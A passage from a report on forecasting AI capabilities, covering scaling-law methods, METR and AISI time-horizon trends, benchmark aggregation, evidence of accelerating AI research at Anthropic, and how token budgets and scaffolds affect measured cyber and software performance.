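Ruan and colleagues normally fitted the curve to 47 weaker models and tested it on 30 stronger ones. The curve predicted the rise of four supposedly emergent abilities, including unscrambling words and multiplying two-digit numbers, much better than compute did. They also used weaker models' results to predict how well GPT-4 would perform as an agent, though this test had only one or two models to predict on each benchmark. In May 2024 they published their fitted formulas in advance, and the curves held up well when they later checked them on 20 new models, including Llama 3.1 with 405 billion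 parameters.

This is good evidence that general ability predicts many specific ones. But the formula requires the new model's scores on the ordinary benchmarks, so it is most useful after a model exists, for estimating its score on an expensive test from its scores on cheap ones. Some of the weaker models must also do slightly better than chance on the target task. If every known model scores zero, many curves fit equally well but rise at very different points.

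### The 2025 forecasts for software and hacking

A forecast of future models has to estimate their general ability too. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) did this in two steps:

general ability = c × release date + d

benchmark score = σ(e × general ability + f)

They measured general ability with either Ruan and colleagues' first component or an Elo rating, a score based on which of two models' answers people prefer. They fitted the straight line only to the best models of each period, because they wanted to predict the frontier, but they fitted the sigmoid to all the models. For comparison, they also predicted from training compute instead of release date, and predicted scores directly without first predicting general ability.

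The backtest used 38 models and six benchmarks. Pimpale and colleagues sorted the models into four groups by release date, then repeatedly used the earlier groups to predict the next one. The table gives the typical error (the root mean square) in percentage points.

| Method | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prediction | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
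| Through first component | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The most accurate method predicted the first component from release date, then performance from that component. Pimpale and colleagues instead used Elo ratings for their real forecasts because those were available for nearly every frontier model. Few models were at the frontier in each group, and some test periods lasted only two months, so the backtest is weak evidence of how accurate their year-ahead forecasts are.

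Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (February 2025) presented forecasts for SWE-bench Verified, in which agents fix real software bugs, and Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. For each benchmark, it gave a low forecast for agents with a simple scaffold and a high one for agents with the best public scaffolds. Scaffolding made a large difference for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with the simple scaffold and 62% with the best one.

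| Benchmark | Low forecast for January 2026 | High forecast for January 2026 | A score shortly before |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 80.9% (Claude Opus 4.5) |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 89% (Claude Opus 4.5) |

The software forecast was good. Trilogy AI's *Anthropic Releases Claude Opus 4.5* reports that Anthropic released the model on 24 November 2025. It was the first model to pass 80%, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Unveils Claude Opus 4.5, to Challenge ChatGPT & Gemini*. The high forecast was only about six points above Opus 4.5's score, with more than a month still to go.

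The hacking forecast was much too low. It implied that the best agents would succeed 66% of the time in January, but Anthropic later reported that Opus 4.5 succeeded 89% of the time. Anthropic used a subset of 35 challenges, so the comparison isn't exact, but a gap of 23 points is large. Pimpale and colleagues had expected the best agents to reach 90% around December 2026, with a 95% interval from April 2026 to April 2029. Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview had both passed 90% by April 2026. AI World reports that Anthropic had already declared the test saturated by the time Mythos Preview solved every challenge on its first attempt.

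Part of the error probably came from elicitation. The high and low Cybench forecasts were close together because few people had yet tried to get the best performance from agents on that benchmark. TakeoverBench, a website that tracks dangerous capabilities, lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) at 55%, the same as the low forecast. Someone who saw that score in late 2025 could have thought that progress was matching the forecast.

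Pimpale and colleagues had also warned that their forecasts might be too cautious, because most of their data came from models that improved mainly through pretraining, not from reasoning models. A method based on weaker models could not account well for a change that had barely affected those models. Fitting straight lines to calendar time raises further problems, but the Cybench error alone shows that a method can predict performance well on one benchmark and badly underestimate it on another.

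### How often does the pattern hold?

Published forecasts tend to concern tasks on which a method worked. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) classified all 46 tasks from an earlier study, checking whether performance followed a straight line against a suitably transformed measure of loss. It did on 18 tasks (39%). On the others, the results were too noisy, showed no trend, got worse with scale, changed direction or rose abruptly.

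Small choices could also change the answer. Researchers compared two collections of training text to see which gave better results on a question-answering test at the same loss. The ranking reversed when they measured loss on computer code instead of web text. Scores on CommonsenseQA rose and fell in one study but improved smoothly in another, which used a different model design and a different number of answer options.

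Lourie and colleagues based the 39% figure on two research projects and tested only one shape of curve, so it is not a general success rate for forecasting. A sigmoid might fit some of the tasks with abrupt rises, and the researchers expect methods to improve. But an evaluator who wants to forecast one dangerous skill should first check that the skill has followed a regular pattern in similar models.

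### Forecasting one training run

A forecast that is correct for a typical model can still be wrong about the next one. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) compares ten versions of Pythia at each of several sizes, differing only in their random seeds. Some of the smaller versions never learned the simple task of continuing a repeated sequence. All ten learned it at 160 million and 410 million parameters, but could learn it at different points in training. Larger models learned it earlier on average.

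Howe tried to forecast this timing for individual runs, using the component that forms before a model learns to copy. He recorded his rules publicly before each main test. After calibrating on 15 small models, he predicted a 300-step interval in which copying would appear for each of 15 others, and all 15 predictions were correct. He then fixed the rule and tried it on wider models trained on less repetitive data, and it was right all ten times. With a new artificial language, it was right nine times out of ten, which is the expected rate for a 90% interval.

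The fixed rule had a weakness, which Howe found by changing how the models trained. Halving the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights, more than doubled the gap between the early sign and the ability. Across 80 runs, however, the sign appeared at a fairly constant fraction of the time to emergence, about 84%. He therefore replaced the rule with

predicted time of emergence = 1.19 × time of the early sign

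and gave an interval from 1.11 to 1.36 times. It was correct in all five runs of a new test. If the same ratio held for a frontier model, which nobody has shown, a sign that appeared ten weeks into training would give about two weeks' notice.

In Howe's experiments on grokking, the alarm that best avoided false positives in ordinary runs stopped giving useful warning when he altered the training. Another method, which required no knowledge of how the ability worked, seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning. But it raised false alarms in a planned confirmation test and turned out to be detecting mainly his changes to the training.

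Howe says this is far from ready for use on frontier models. Researchers know the precursor of copying, but not the precursors of most abilities that worry governments. Howe measured false alarms using similar training runs in which the ability could not form, but a company usually trains a frontier model only once, so it has no such runs. A change in the training method could also make the calibration inaccurate. Howe cannot explain why the fraction is 84%, and he kept the advance records in his own public repository instead of with a third party.

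He found the same early sign before copying emerged in three families of public models, including Pythia and OLMo 2. This is evidence that the order of events holds outside his own experiments, but it can't test forecasts for individual models because public checkpoints are too far apart and each model design has too few runs. He suggests that companies next build a library of training runs in which they deliberately prevent an ability from forming.

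### What an outside evaluator lacks

The methods that look most closely at a particular model need information that companies rarely share.

| Method | What it requires | Main obstacle for an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Counting rare successes | Smaller models built in the same way, their size or compute, and many attempts | Companies seldom provide a full family or its training details |
| Finetuning | Checkpoints, the loss of each, and permission to train them | Companies keep checkpoints and losses private |
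| Observational scaling laws | Comparable benchmark scores for many models | The next model has no scores yet |
| Two-step forecasts | Release dates, ratings and past scores | There are few frontier models, and the best set-ups may be secret |
| Signs inside the model | Weights from many checkpoints, a known precursor and comparison runs | Outsiders cannot see the training run, and comparison runs may not exist |

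OpenAI's report on its successful forecast described the method but withheld GPT-4's size and training compute, so outsiders could not repeat the calculation. Even among open models, Schaeffer and colleagues found only Pythia suitable for their experiment, because other families had too few checkpoints or their developers did not disclose how much text each model was trained on. Pimpale and colleagues used release dates partly because companies no longer published compute figures for most frontier models.

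An evaluator could practise on open models, for instance by testing whether performance on a hacking task improves smoothly or depends on a skill that appears suddenly. But the results may not apply to a company's models if they were trained on different data, and Lourie and colleagues found that much smaller differences than that can change the pattern.

The company could also make the forecast itself. In 2023, OpenAI said it planned to register predictions for various capabilities before starting large training runs, and hoped others would do the same. An institute such as AISI could hold these predictions under seal and compare them with its own test results, without receiving the smaller models. It would learn most from forecasts that included the problems the smaller models had never solved, which OpenAI's HumanEval forecast left out.

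## What do trends in test scores predict, and when do they break?

Researchers without access to a company's checkpoints can still plot the scores of its released models against their release dates. The scores often form a fairly regular line, and the simplest forecast is to extend it. AISI and METR both do this with time horizons, because percentage scores cannot exceed 100%, while task length has no upper limit.

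### How to compute a time horizon

METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It starts by timing professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years' relevant experience on average and are asked to finish each task as quickly as they can. Each task typically gets about four attempts. METR excludes failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which a single very slow person affects less than an ordinary average. For example, times of one, two and four hours would give a human time of two hours.

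An AI agent then attempts each task six times. A program scores the attempts, and reviewers check suspicious ones for cheating. METR says the whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks.

The next step is to fit a curve showing how the agent's success falls as tasks get longer. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write METR's curve as

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂ t

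where p is the probability of success and t is the human time. A more capable agent has a higher α, and β describes how much harder a task becomes for the agent each time its length doubles. At a 50% chance of success the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β). At 80% the left side is about 1.39, so the 80% horizon is 2^((α − 1.39)/β). If α is 4.2, β is 0.6 and t is in minutes, the agent has a 50% horizon of 128 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 26.

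Finally, the researchers take the models that set a record when they came out and fit a straight line to the logarithms of their horizons:

log₂ horizon = a + b × release date

If dates are in months, the doubling time is 1 ÷ b months. Nguyen and Fithian point out that the method does not use release dates before this step, so it does not build exponential growth into the horizons.

A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of a task, measured by how long a person would take to finish it. An agent usually finishes such a task several times faster. The two hours are for a person new to the project, such as a freelance contractor, because METR's tasks require little background knowledge.

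A model's success rate can vary widely among tasks about as long as its 50% horizon. METR put GPT-5's horizon at about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. A government worried about one particular two-hour attack therefore needs to know whether the model succeeds at that attack always, sometimes or never.

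### Two series, several doubling times

AISI applies the method to cyber tasks and focuses on the 80% horizon. For example, it estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months, but by February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, for models released since reasoning models emerged in late 2024. AISI doesn't say which period the November estimate covers, so part of the change could come from a different starting date. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then scored well above both trends, and AISI gave no new doubling time that included them.

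The series has several weak points. AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. Few people have attempted the six tasks of eight hours or more under timed conditions. Limiting models to 2.5 million tokens and a simple scaffold makes them comparable but understates what they can do. To check whether one unusual model had produced the trend, AISI left out each model in turn, and the doubling time from before Mythos Preview stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This suggests that the trend doesn't depend on any one model, but the check didn't test the tasks or the human times.

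METR's software series covers a longer period, and its doubling time depends heavily on the start date chosen for the trend line. Most of the figures in the table come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which re-estimated 14 models on the enlarged set of 228 tasks. AISI calculated the last row from METR's data.

| Series | Models | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR software, 50% | 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
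| METR software, 50% | Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| METR software, 50% | Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |
| AISI cyber, 80% | November 2025 estimate | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| AISI cyber, 80% | Since late 2024 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| METR software, 80% | Since late 2024, without Mythos Preview | 4.2 months | 7.2 times |

Including Mythos Preview lowers the last doubling time only slightly, to four months. The two organisations' recent figures are similar even though they used different tasks, which is good evidence of rapid progress. It is weaker evidence that the doubling time is exactly four or five months, because many of the same models appear in both series and METR's data also produce a figure of less than three months.

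METR's further update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The new tests include much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that the exponential trend has continued on some abilities and gives the doubling time on METR's earlier chart as four months.

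### Would different tasks give a different trend?

METR's trend changed when it enlarged its task set, even though most of the models were the same. Estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. Lower estimates for old models and higher ones for new models make the trend steeper, and the doubling time for the period since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. A government that saw only the two doubling times might have concluded that AI progress was speeding up.

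Human times are uncertain too. METR had measured them for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the trend with different assumptions to test how much such uncertainty matters. Taking failed human attempts into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a consistent error as large as the typical difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every case.

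An error that doubles every estimate of how long tasks take humans also doubles every time horizon, which moves the trend line up without changing its slope. An error that grows with the length of the task is more serious. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, the long tasks would look shorter than they are for a typical expert, and progress would look too slow. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR.

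Equal multiples of human time may also represent unequal amounts of progress. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed results from 26 models and estimated from the data how difficulty rises with human time. Difficulty for AI barely increased between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, but rose fairly steadily outside that range. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. Their version predicted held-out results better than METR's did.

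On METR's estimates, the best models crossed this easy stretch between GPT-4 in early 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025. Some of the rapid growth in those years may therefore be due to the tasks rather than the models. That does not explain the growth since then, which took place where the relationship is close to a straight line. AISI would need to check its cyber tasks in a similar way, because the flat stretch may be in a different place or may not exist.

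*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) takes the objection further. It argues that no existing scale of AI ability works like a thermometer, on which each extra degree means the same amount of extra heat. A benchmark can show that one model is better than another, but a small rise in score could reflect a huge gain in ability, and a huge rise could reflect a small gain. If Lewis is right, the question of whether AI in general is accelerating has no clear answer. Officials can still ask narrower questions, such as when models will reliably complete a certain kind of ten-hour attack, because the answer does not depend on whether a ten-hour attack takes twice as much capability as a five-hour one.

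### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

Most benchmarks last too short a time to show a long trend. Old models score zero on the new ones, and new models get nearly everything right on the old ones. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues joined them together with the formula

score = σ(slope × (ability − difficulty))

Here σ is the same S-shaped curve that Ruan and colleagues used. Each model has one ability, and each benchmark has one difficulty and one slope. A model scores 50% when its ability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Fitting adjusts all these numbers together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones.

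The method can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. Suppose an old model scores 50% on an easy benchmark, a new model scores 50% on a hard one, and a third model scores 90% on the easy benchmark and 10% on the hard one. If both slopes equal 1, the third model is 2.2 units above the old model and 2.2 units below the new one, so the new model is 4.4 units above the old one.

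Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. On their ability scale, the best models improved by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Ability on this scale also correlated closely with the logarithm of METR's time horizon, which suggests that both measures capture much of the same progress.

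A single score hides specialised strengths. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a software benchmark and worse on one that involved locating images. A jump in hacking ability alone could likewise go unnoticed when averaged with scores for mathematics, reasoning and general knowledge, so an institute worried about cyberattacks needs a separate cyber index.

Ho and colleagues detect changes in the pace of progress by fitting two joined lines to scores. On real scores, the lines met in April 2024, several months before the first reasoning models came out. The pace rose from 0.35 units a year before that point to 0.69 after it.

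In simulations, the size of an acceleration made little difference to how quickly the method detected it. Noise in the scores mattered much more, and detection took about four times as long when the noise rose from half the usual level to four times that level. The method raised false alarms in 14% to 54% of simulations without any acceleration, depending on the noise and the period covered. It was also slower when the acceleration affected only a quarter of the models, which is a problem if one company pulls ahead of the rest.

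A combined trend can also speed up even when none of its parts does. Todd gives an example from AI companies' revenue in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* OpenAI's revenue has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold, so their combined growth rate rises as Anthropic's share increases. A chart of the best models could bend upwards in the same way when a company that was already improving faster takes the lead. More frequent releases can have a similar effect, so Epoch AI repeated its analysis using daily values instead of one point per release.

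### What METR found inside Anthropic

Anthropic let METR examine internal data, which gave METR much better evidence for checking a possible acceleration. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and the use of AI, and held about 15 interviews. According to Bot Mutiny, METR took no payment from Anthropic but received free tokens.

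METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The public evidence is mainly Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, on which progress was 1.9 times as fast. METR got a lower figure, 1.4, from all companies' models and considered two explanations for the difference. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

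METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current speed-up, but thought other causes had probably contributed in late 2025. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help.

Anthropic redacted evidence that included important intermediate measurements, estimates of how fast training methods were improving, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. It said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence. METR noted that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it would not necessarily settle the matter.

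Other parts of the process also call for some caution. Anthropic withdrew a planned check of how it divided its compute between improving capabilities and safety work. One METR team member had negotiated for a job at Anthropic and turned down an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. That gives it a reason to be gentle, though it still complained publicly about missing evidence and reported that Anthropic was moving unusually fast.

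The assessment also bears on whether Mythos Preview was a one-off jump. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that the released models alone could fit a single jump followed by a return to the old pace. He argues that the unreleased models on METR's chart rule this out because their results keep rising faster than the old trend. Including them raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. This is a reasonable argument for a faster trend, but it rests on a few models that outsiders cannot test.

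If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have increased the amount of research work by much more, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. AI progress comes from both training compute and better methods. Growth in compute has not sped up, so methods must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast. Better methods require both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If both matter equally, work must increase by the square of the gain in methods, or four to nine times. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times because good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easier ones.

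Anthropic staff informally estimated a gain of about 12 times, which is close to Cotra's figure. The agreement is only weak support for her figure, since self-reports of productivity are unreliable and small changes to her assumptions would give quite different answers. Her argument still implies that a faster trend would slow if AI's contribution stopped growing while ideas kept getting harder to find, and would speed up further if each new model accelerated research even more.

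A company may also be late to recognise a change of pace. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic said in an amended securities filing on 10 November that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, citing what it expected from future models more than what it had observed in current ones.

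### Why the largest jumps are the hardest to size

A time horizon estimate is most precise when a model succeeds at some long tasks and fails at others, but a very large jump in capability removes the failures. Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's longest tasks on every attempt, even with the token limit. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the limit. Both models were therefore well ahead of their predecessors, but there is almost no data for calculating how far.

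A perfect score is consistent with very different time horizons. If a model succeeds in all 60 of its attempts at ten-hour tasks, its true success rate is at least 95%, at the 95% confidence level. On the curve used earlier, with β still 0.6, a true rate of exactly 95% gives an 80% horizon of about 60 hours. A true rate of 99.9% gives a horizon of nearly 6,000 hours, or about three years of full-time work.

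Even the lower figure rests on unsupported assumptions. Ten attempts at each of six tasks provide less information than one attempt at each of 60, because a model that solves a task once will often solve it again. The calculation also assumes that success falls at the same rate beyond ten hours, and AISI's tasks are too short to test this.

Uncertainty in a model's measured time horizon can make it unclear whether the model beat the trend, as with Claude Opus 4.6. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that METR put its 50% horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Opus 4.5 had come out two and a half months earlier with a horizon of about five hours, so METR's long-run doubling time of 196 days predicted about six and a half hours for Opus 4.6. The central estimate puts Opus 4.6 nearly six months ahead of trend, but the interval runs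 from two months behind to 21 months ahead. Mythos Preview, a later model, went further beyond the range of the tests.

AISI's token limit keeps scores low enough to measure. But newer models gain more from extra tokens, so the limit could also hide part of the jump that AISI wants to detect.

Combining benchmarks helps only if some of them are still difficult. METR noted that the benchmarks in Anthropic's index were increasingly saturated too. New benchmarks can restore the upper end of the scale, but Ho and colleagues found that their difficulty is uncertain at first and probably overestimated, because few models have done well on them. The best remedy is to prepare harder tasks before models saturate the existing ones. AISI has been developing new cyber ranges with active defences, but a realistic task that takes an expert 100 hours is slow to build and expensive to test on people.

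### Why extend a line that may break?

The best argument for extrapolation is its record over several years. METR's original trend covered models from 2019 to early 2025, and METR found that newer models improved at a consistent rate during 2025. Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, an article critical of the chart, quotes the AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting group, calling METR's series the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI.

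Exponential growth also makes forecast dates less sensitive than scores to measurement error. If horizons double every four months, overestimating or underestimating the current horizon by a factor of two shifts the date by only four months. An error in the doubling time shifts the date more. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and METR later put its 50% horizon at 320 minutes. Counting from the release date, horizons would have reached a 40-hour working week in August 2026 on the trend since 2024, in December 2026 on the trend since 2023, and in June 2027 on the trend since 2019. That ten-month spread is too wide for planning an emergency exercise, but narrow enough for a government to conclude that it should not wait until 2028 to recruit the staff it needs.

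The shape of the curve is harder to choose, because a good fit to past scores is weak evidence of when growth will slow. In its 2025 paper, METR found that an exponential fitted the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. It rejected an S-shaped curve because growth had shown no sign of slowing. But the early part of an S-shaped curve looks exponential, and small differences in the data can lead to very different estimates of its ceiling.

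Early in 2026, *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicted that growth in time horizons would return to a slower rate in 2026 or 2027. It attributed the rapid pace to companies putting more compute into reinforcement learning, which could no longer expand so quickly once it took up a sizeable share of spending. METR's November results show no sign of a slowdown, but the forecast covers another year.

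Recent forecasts have mostly been too low. Ho and colleagues found that a forecast made in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the following year's progress, although they deliberately chose a date just before reasoning models appeared. AISI's eight-month estimate was soon too slow, and two models then beat its 4.7-month estimate. Pimpale and colleagues' Cybench forecast was also too low. These cases overlap too much to count as independent tests, but a forecaster in 2026 would be wise to allow for larger errors above the trend line than below it.

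AISI warns that its fitted curve is "not a future prediction, nor a fixed law". It also says its evidence does not show how the pace will change, when AI will reach a particular ability, or how well models would do against defended systems. This caution is justified, but governments still have to decide how many people to hire and which defences to build first. If AISI publishes a doubling time without a forecast, officials will probably extend the line themselves, with less idea of how uncertain it is. AISI could help by publishing a forecast range based on several starting dates and recording how accurate its earlier ranges were.

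The trends are also most reliable for work that a computer can check. The accelerations Epoch AI found were mainly in programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning can reward correct answers automatically. METR's November update included tasks that require more judgement. METR's staff asked models to design new AI evaluations and considered none of them useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models' weakness at such tasks offers little reassurance about hacking, because many steps in a cyberattack have a clear test of success, such as whether the intruder gets into the system.

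## How much ability do tests miss in models that already exist?

AISI's limit of 2.5 million tokens makes models comparable, but it also makes the trend line understate what the models can do. Evaluators use the term "elicitation gap" for the difference between the ability a test shows and the ability a skilled user could get from the same model. Because of this gap, an unchanged model can still surprise a government. If a criminal group finds a better way to use a year-old model, the threat grows even though there is no new model to test.

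Nobody can measure all the ability a test misses, because that would require knowing the best possible way to use the model. Evaluators can only try harder to get good results from the model and see how much the score rises, so they probably underestimate how much the test missed.

### The claim of five to twenty times more compute

AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from July 2025, compares the benefits of elicitation to a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. AISI did not name the research behind this claim, but Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, had reported the same figures and are the likely source. They reviewed 14 techniques and converted the improvements into training compute where they had enough data:

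compute-equivalent gain = C′ ÷ C

Here C is the compute used to train a model, and C′ is the compute it would take to train a model that scores as well without the technique. Most of the gains were above 5, and some were above 20. For example, Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model finetuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat the much larger GPT-3 on tests of facts and arithmetic. GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much compute, so the gain from the tools was at least about 20. Asking a model to think step by step gave a gain of more than 9 on many benchmarks.

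If training compute grows fivefold a year, a gain equivalent to five to twenty times the training compute represents one to two years of growth. These techniques are also far cheaper than that growth, since finetuning for them typically cost less than 1% of the original training. Many people who could not afford to train a frontier model could therefore improve one.

The figure is now mainly of historical interest. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and had little confidence in any single estimate. The gains were specific to certain tasks. One kind of finetuning produced a gain of more than 3,900-fold for following instructions, but no gain on many other language tests. Developers have since built several of the techniques into their models. A reasoning model already works step by step, so a tester in 2026 can't expect another ninefold gain from asking it to.

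### Gains measured in 2025 and 2026

Better prompts now seem to bring modest gains on tasks that a model already does fairly well. In *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (2025), structured instructions raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 86% to 91%, and adding more rules raised it to 93%.

Scaffolds can matter much more. The best public scaffold nearly doubled Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on software bugs. AI can now help build scaffolds too, and *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) studies stronger models that design them for weaker ones without changing the weaker model's weights. An old model could therefore become more capable each time a new one comes out, and an evaluator who retests models only when their weights change would miss this.

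The most careful recent measurements come from AISI's *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026). It tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026, all with the same simple scaffold, and tried three ways of using more computing power: raising the token limit above the usual published one, letting the model submit an answer repeatedly, and splitting a fixed budget among ten separate attempts. The table shows the average gains in percentage points.

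| Benchmark | Higher token limit | Repeated submissions | Ten separate attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 11.7 | 6.4 | 2.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 11.9 | 17.3 | 18.9 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 0.3 | 14.2 | 28.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 0.3 | 14.4 | 2.8 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 1.3 | 10.4 | 6.3 |

These gains overlap, so they can't be added together, and the FrontierMath figures come from only 12 problems. Scores on the software benchmarks rose little with a higher token limit because evaluators already allow 7 to 16 million tokens on them, while the usual limit for Humanity's Last Exam is 64,000.

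No technique works best on every test. On HealthBench, separate attempts raised the models' success rate from 50% to 78%, but a tester who tried only longer runs would conclude that the models had reached their limit. The best technique also changes between model generations, so a set-up that worked well for last year's model may understate what this year's can do. Newer models gained less from separate attempts, and three of them did worse on FrontierMath when they had to split their budget across attempts, because they made better use of one long run.

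Further training can produce the largest gains in ability, as in Mao and colleagues' arithmetic experiments, but it is hard to tell how much of that ability the model already had.

### Still rising at 100 million tokens

In cybersecurity tests, a low token limit alone can hide about a year of progress. When the AI Security Institute raised the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task, the 80% time horizon of the best models went from about two hours to about 14. That is 2.8 doublings, which would take 13 months at the institute's earlier estimate of one doubling every 4.7 months.

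The token limit also affects how fast progress appears to be. For models released over the previous year, AISI's horizon trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If the horizon doubled every five months at the lower limit, it would double about every three months at the higher one.

Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed token limit cuts off the longest tasks first, including the sustained attacks that governments worry about most. For each of 289 cyber and software tasks, AISI compared the fewest tokens used in a successful run with the time a person would need. A one-minute task took thousands of tokens and a one-hour task took millions. If that pattern holds, a week's work would take billions. AISI estimates that The Last Ones, its 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, would take an expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with fewer than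 30 million tokens.

A budget of 100 million tokens was too small to show how far the best models could get. In April 2026, AISI found that Mythos Preview was still making progress on the range at that limit, and expected it to improve further with a larger budget. McFadyen and colleagues later compared five models and found that three were still improving at the same limit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had levelled off, apparently because the rest of the attack was too hard for it. A later checkpoint of Mythos Preview had also levelled off, but with high performance. That plateau is weak evidence of a ceiling because it comes from one range and one simple scaffold.

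A large budget matters less if no attacker would pay for it. Irregular therefore proposed measuring the cost per success, which the AI Security Institute and Irregular both calculated for difficult cyber tasks:

cost per success = total cost of all attempts ÷ number of successes

If ten attempts cost $10 each and four succeed, each success costs $25. This cost per success is high when the token limit is low, because few attempts succeed. It falls as the limit rises, then climbs again as more money is spent on attempts that have already gone wrong. Its lowest point roughly indicates what a sensible attacker would spend. As token prices fall, an attacker can afford more tokens, so a model can become more dangerous without changing.

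### How AISI organises its search

Elicitation is partly a craft. AISI found that methods varied between its teams and often did not carry over from one model or task to another. In 2025 its Science of Evaluations team spent two months standardising elicitation. The resulting protocol is a checklist of good practice, and AISI treats the more creative parts as norms that will change with experience.

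Researchers first measure a baseline score with an appropriate simpler set-up, so they can tell how much a new prompt or scaffold adds. They choose the type of analysis and run a pilot study, a small trial that can expose faults before the expensive experiment. They also look for gross failures, such as a model using its tools wrongly, and try the prompting techniques that might help. They report negative results too, so that colleagues don't repeat failed ideas.

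Testers should also match their effort to the attacker the test is meant to represent. Unlike a lone novice, an organised group may have programmers who can build a scaffold, experts who can spot a wrong answer, and enough money to run many agents together. Testing the same model at both levels of effort shows who could use it to do harm.

The protocol also warns against data leakage, which happens when information from the test tasks influences the choice of method. Suppose a model solves half of all tasks of a certain kind, and a researcher tries 30 prompts on the same 20 tasks. Even if the prompts make no difference, the best one will score about 72% on average, by luck. On new tasks, the same prompt would average 50%.

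The remedy is to develop the method on one set of tasks and report its score on another. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is a group of government evaluators that includes AISI. Its guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), refers to AISI's protocol for more detail and suggests dividing the tasks as follows.

| Set | Typical size | Use |
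|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | 2 to 5 tasks | Trying things by hand and reading the model's answers |
| Tuning | 70% to 80% of tasks | Comparing prompts, settings and other choices |
| Evaluation | 20% to 30% of tasks | The final reported score |

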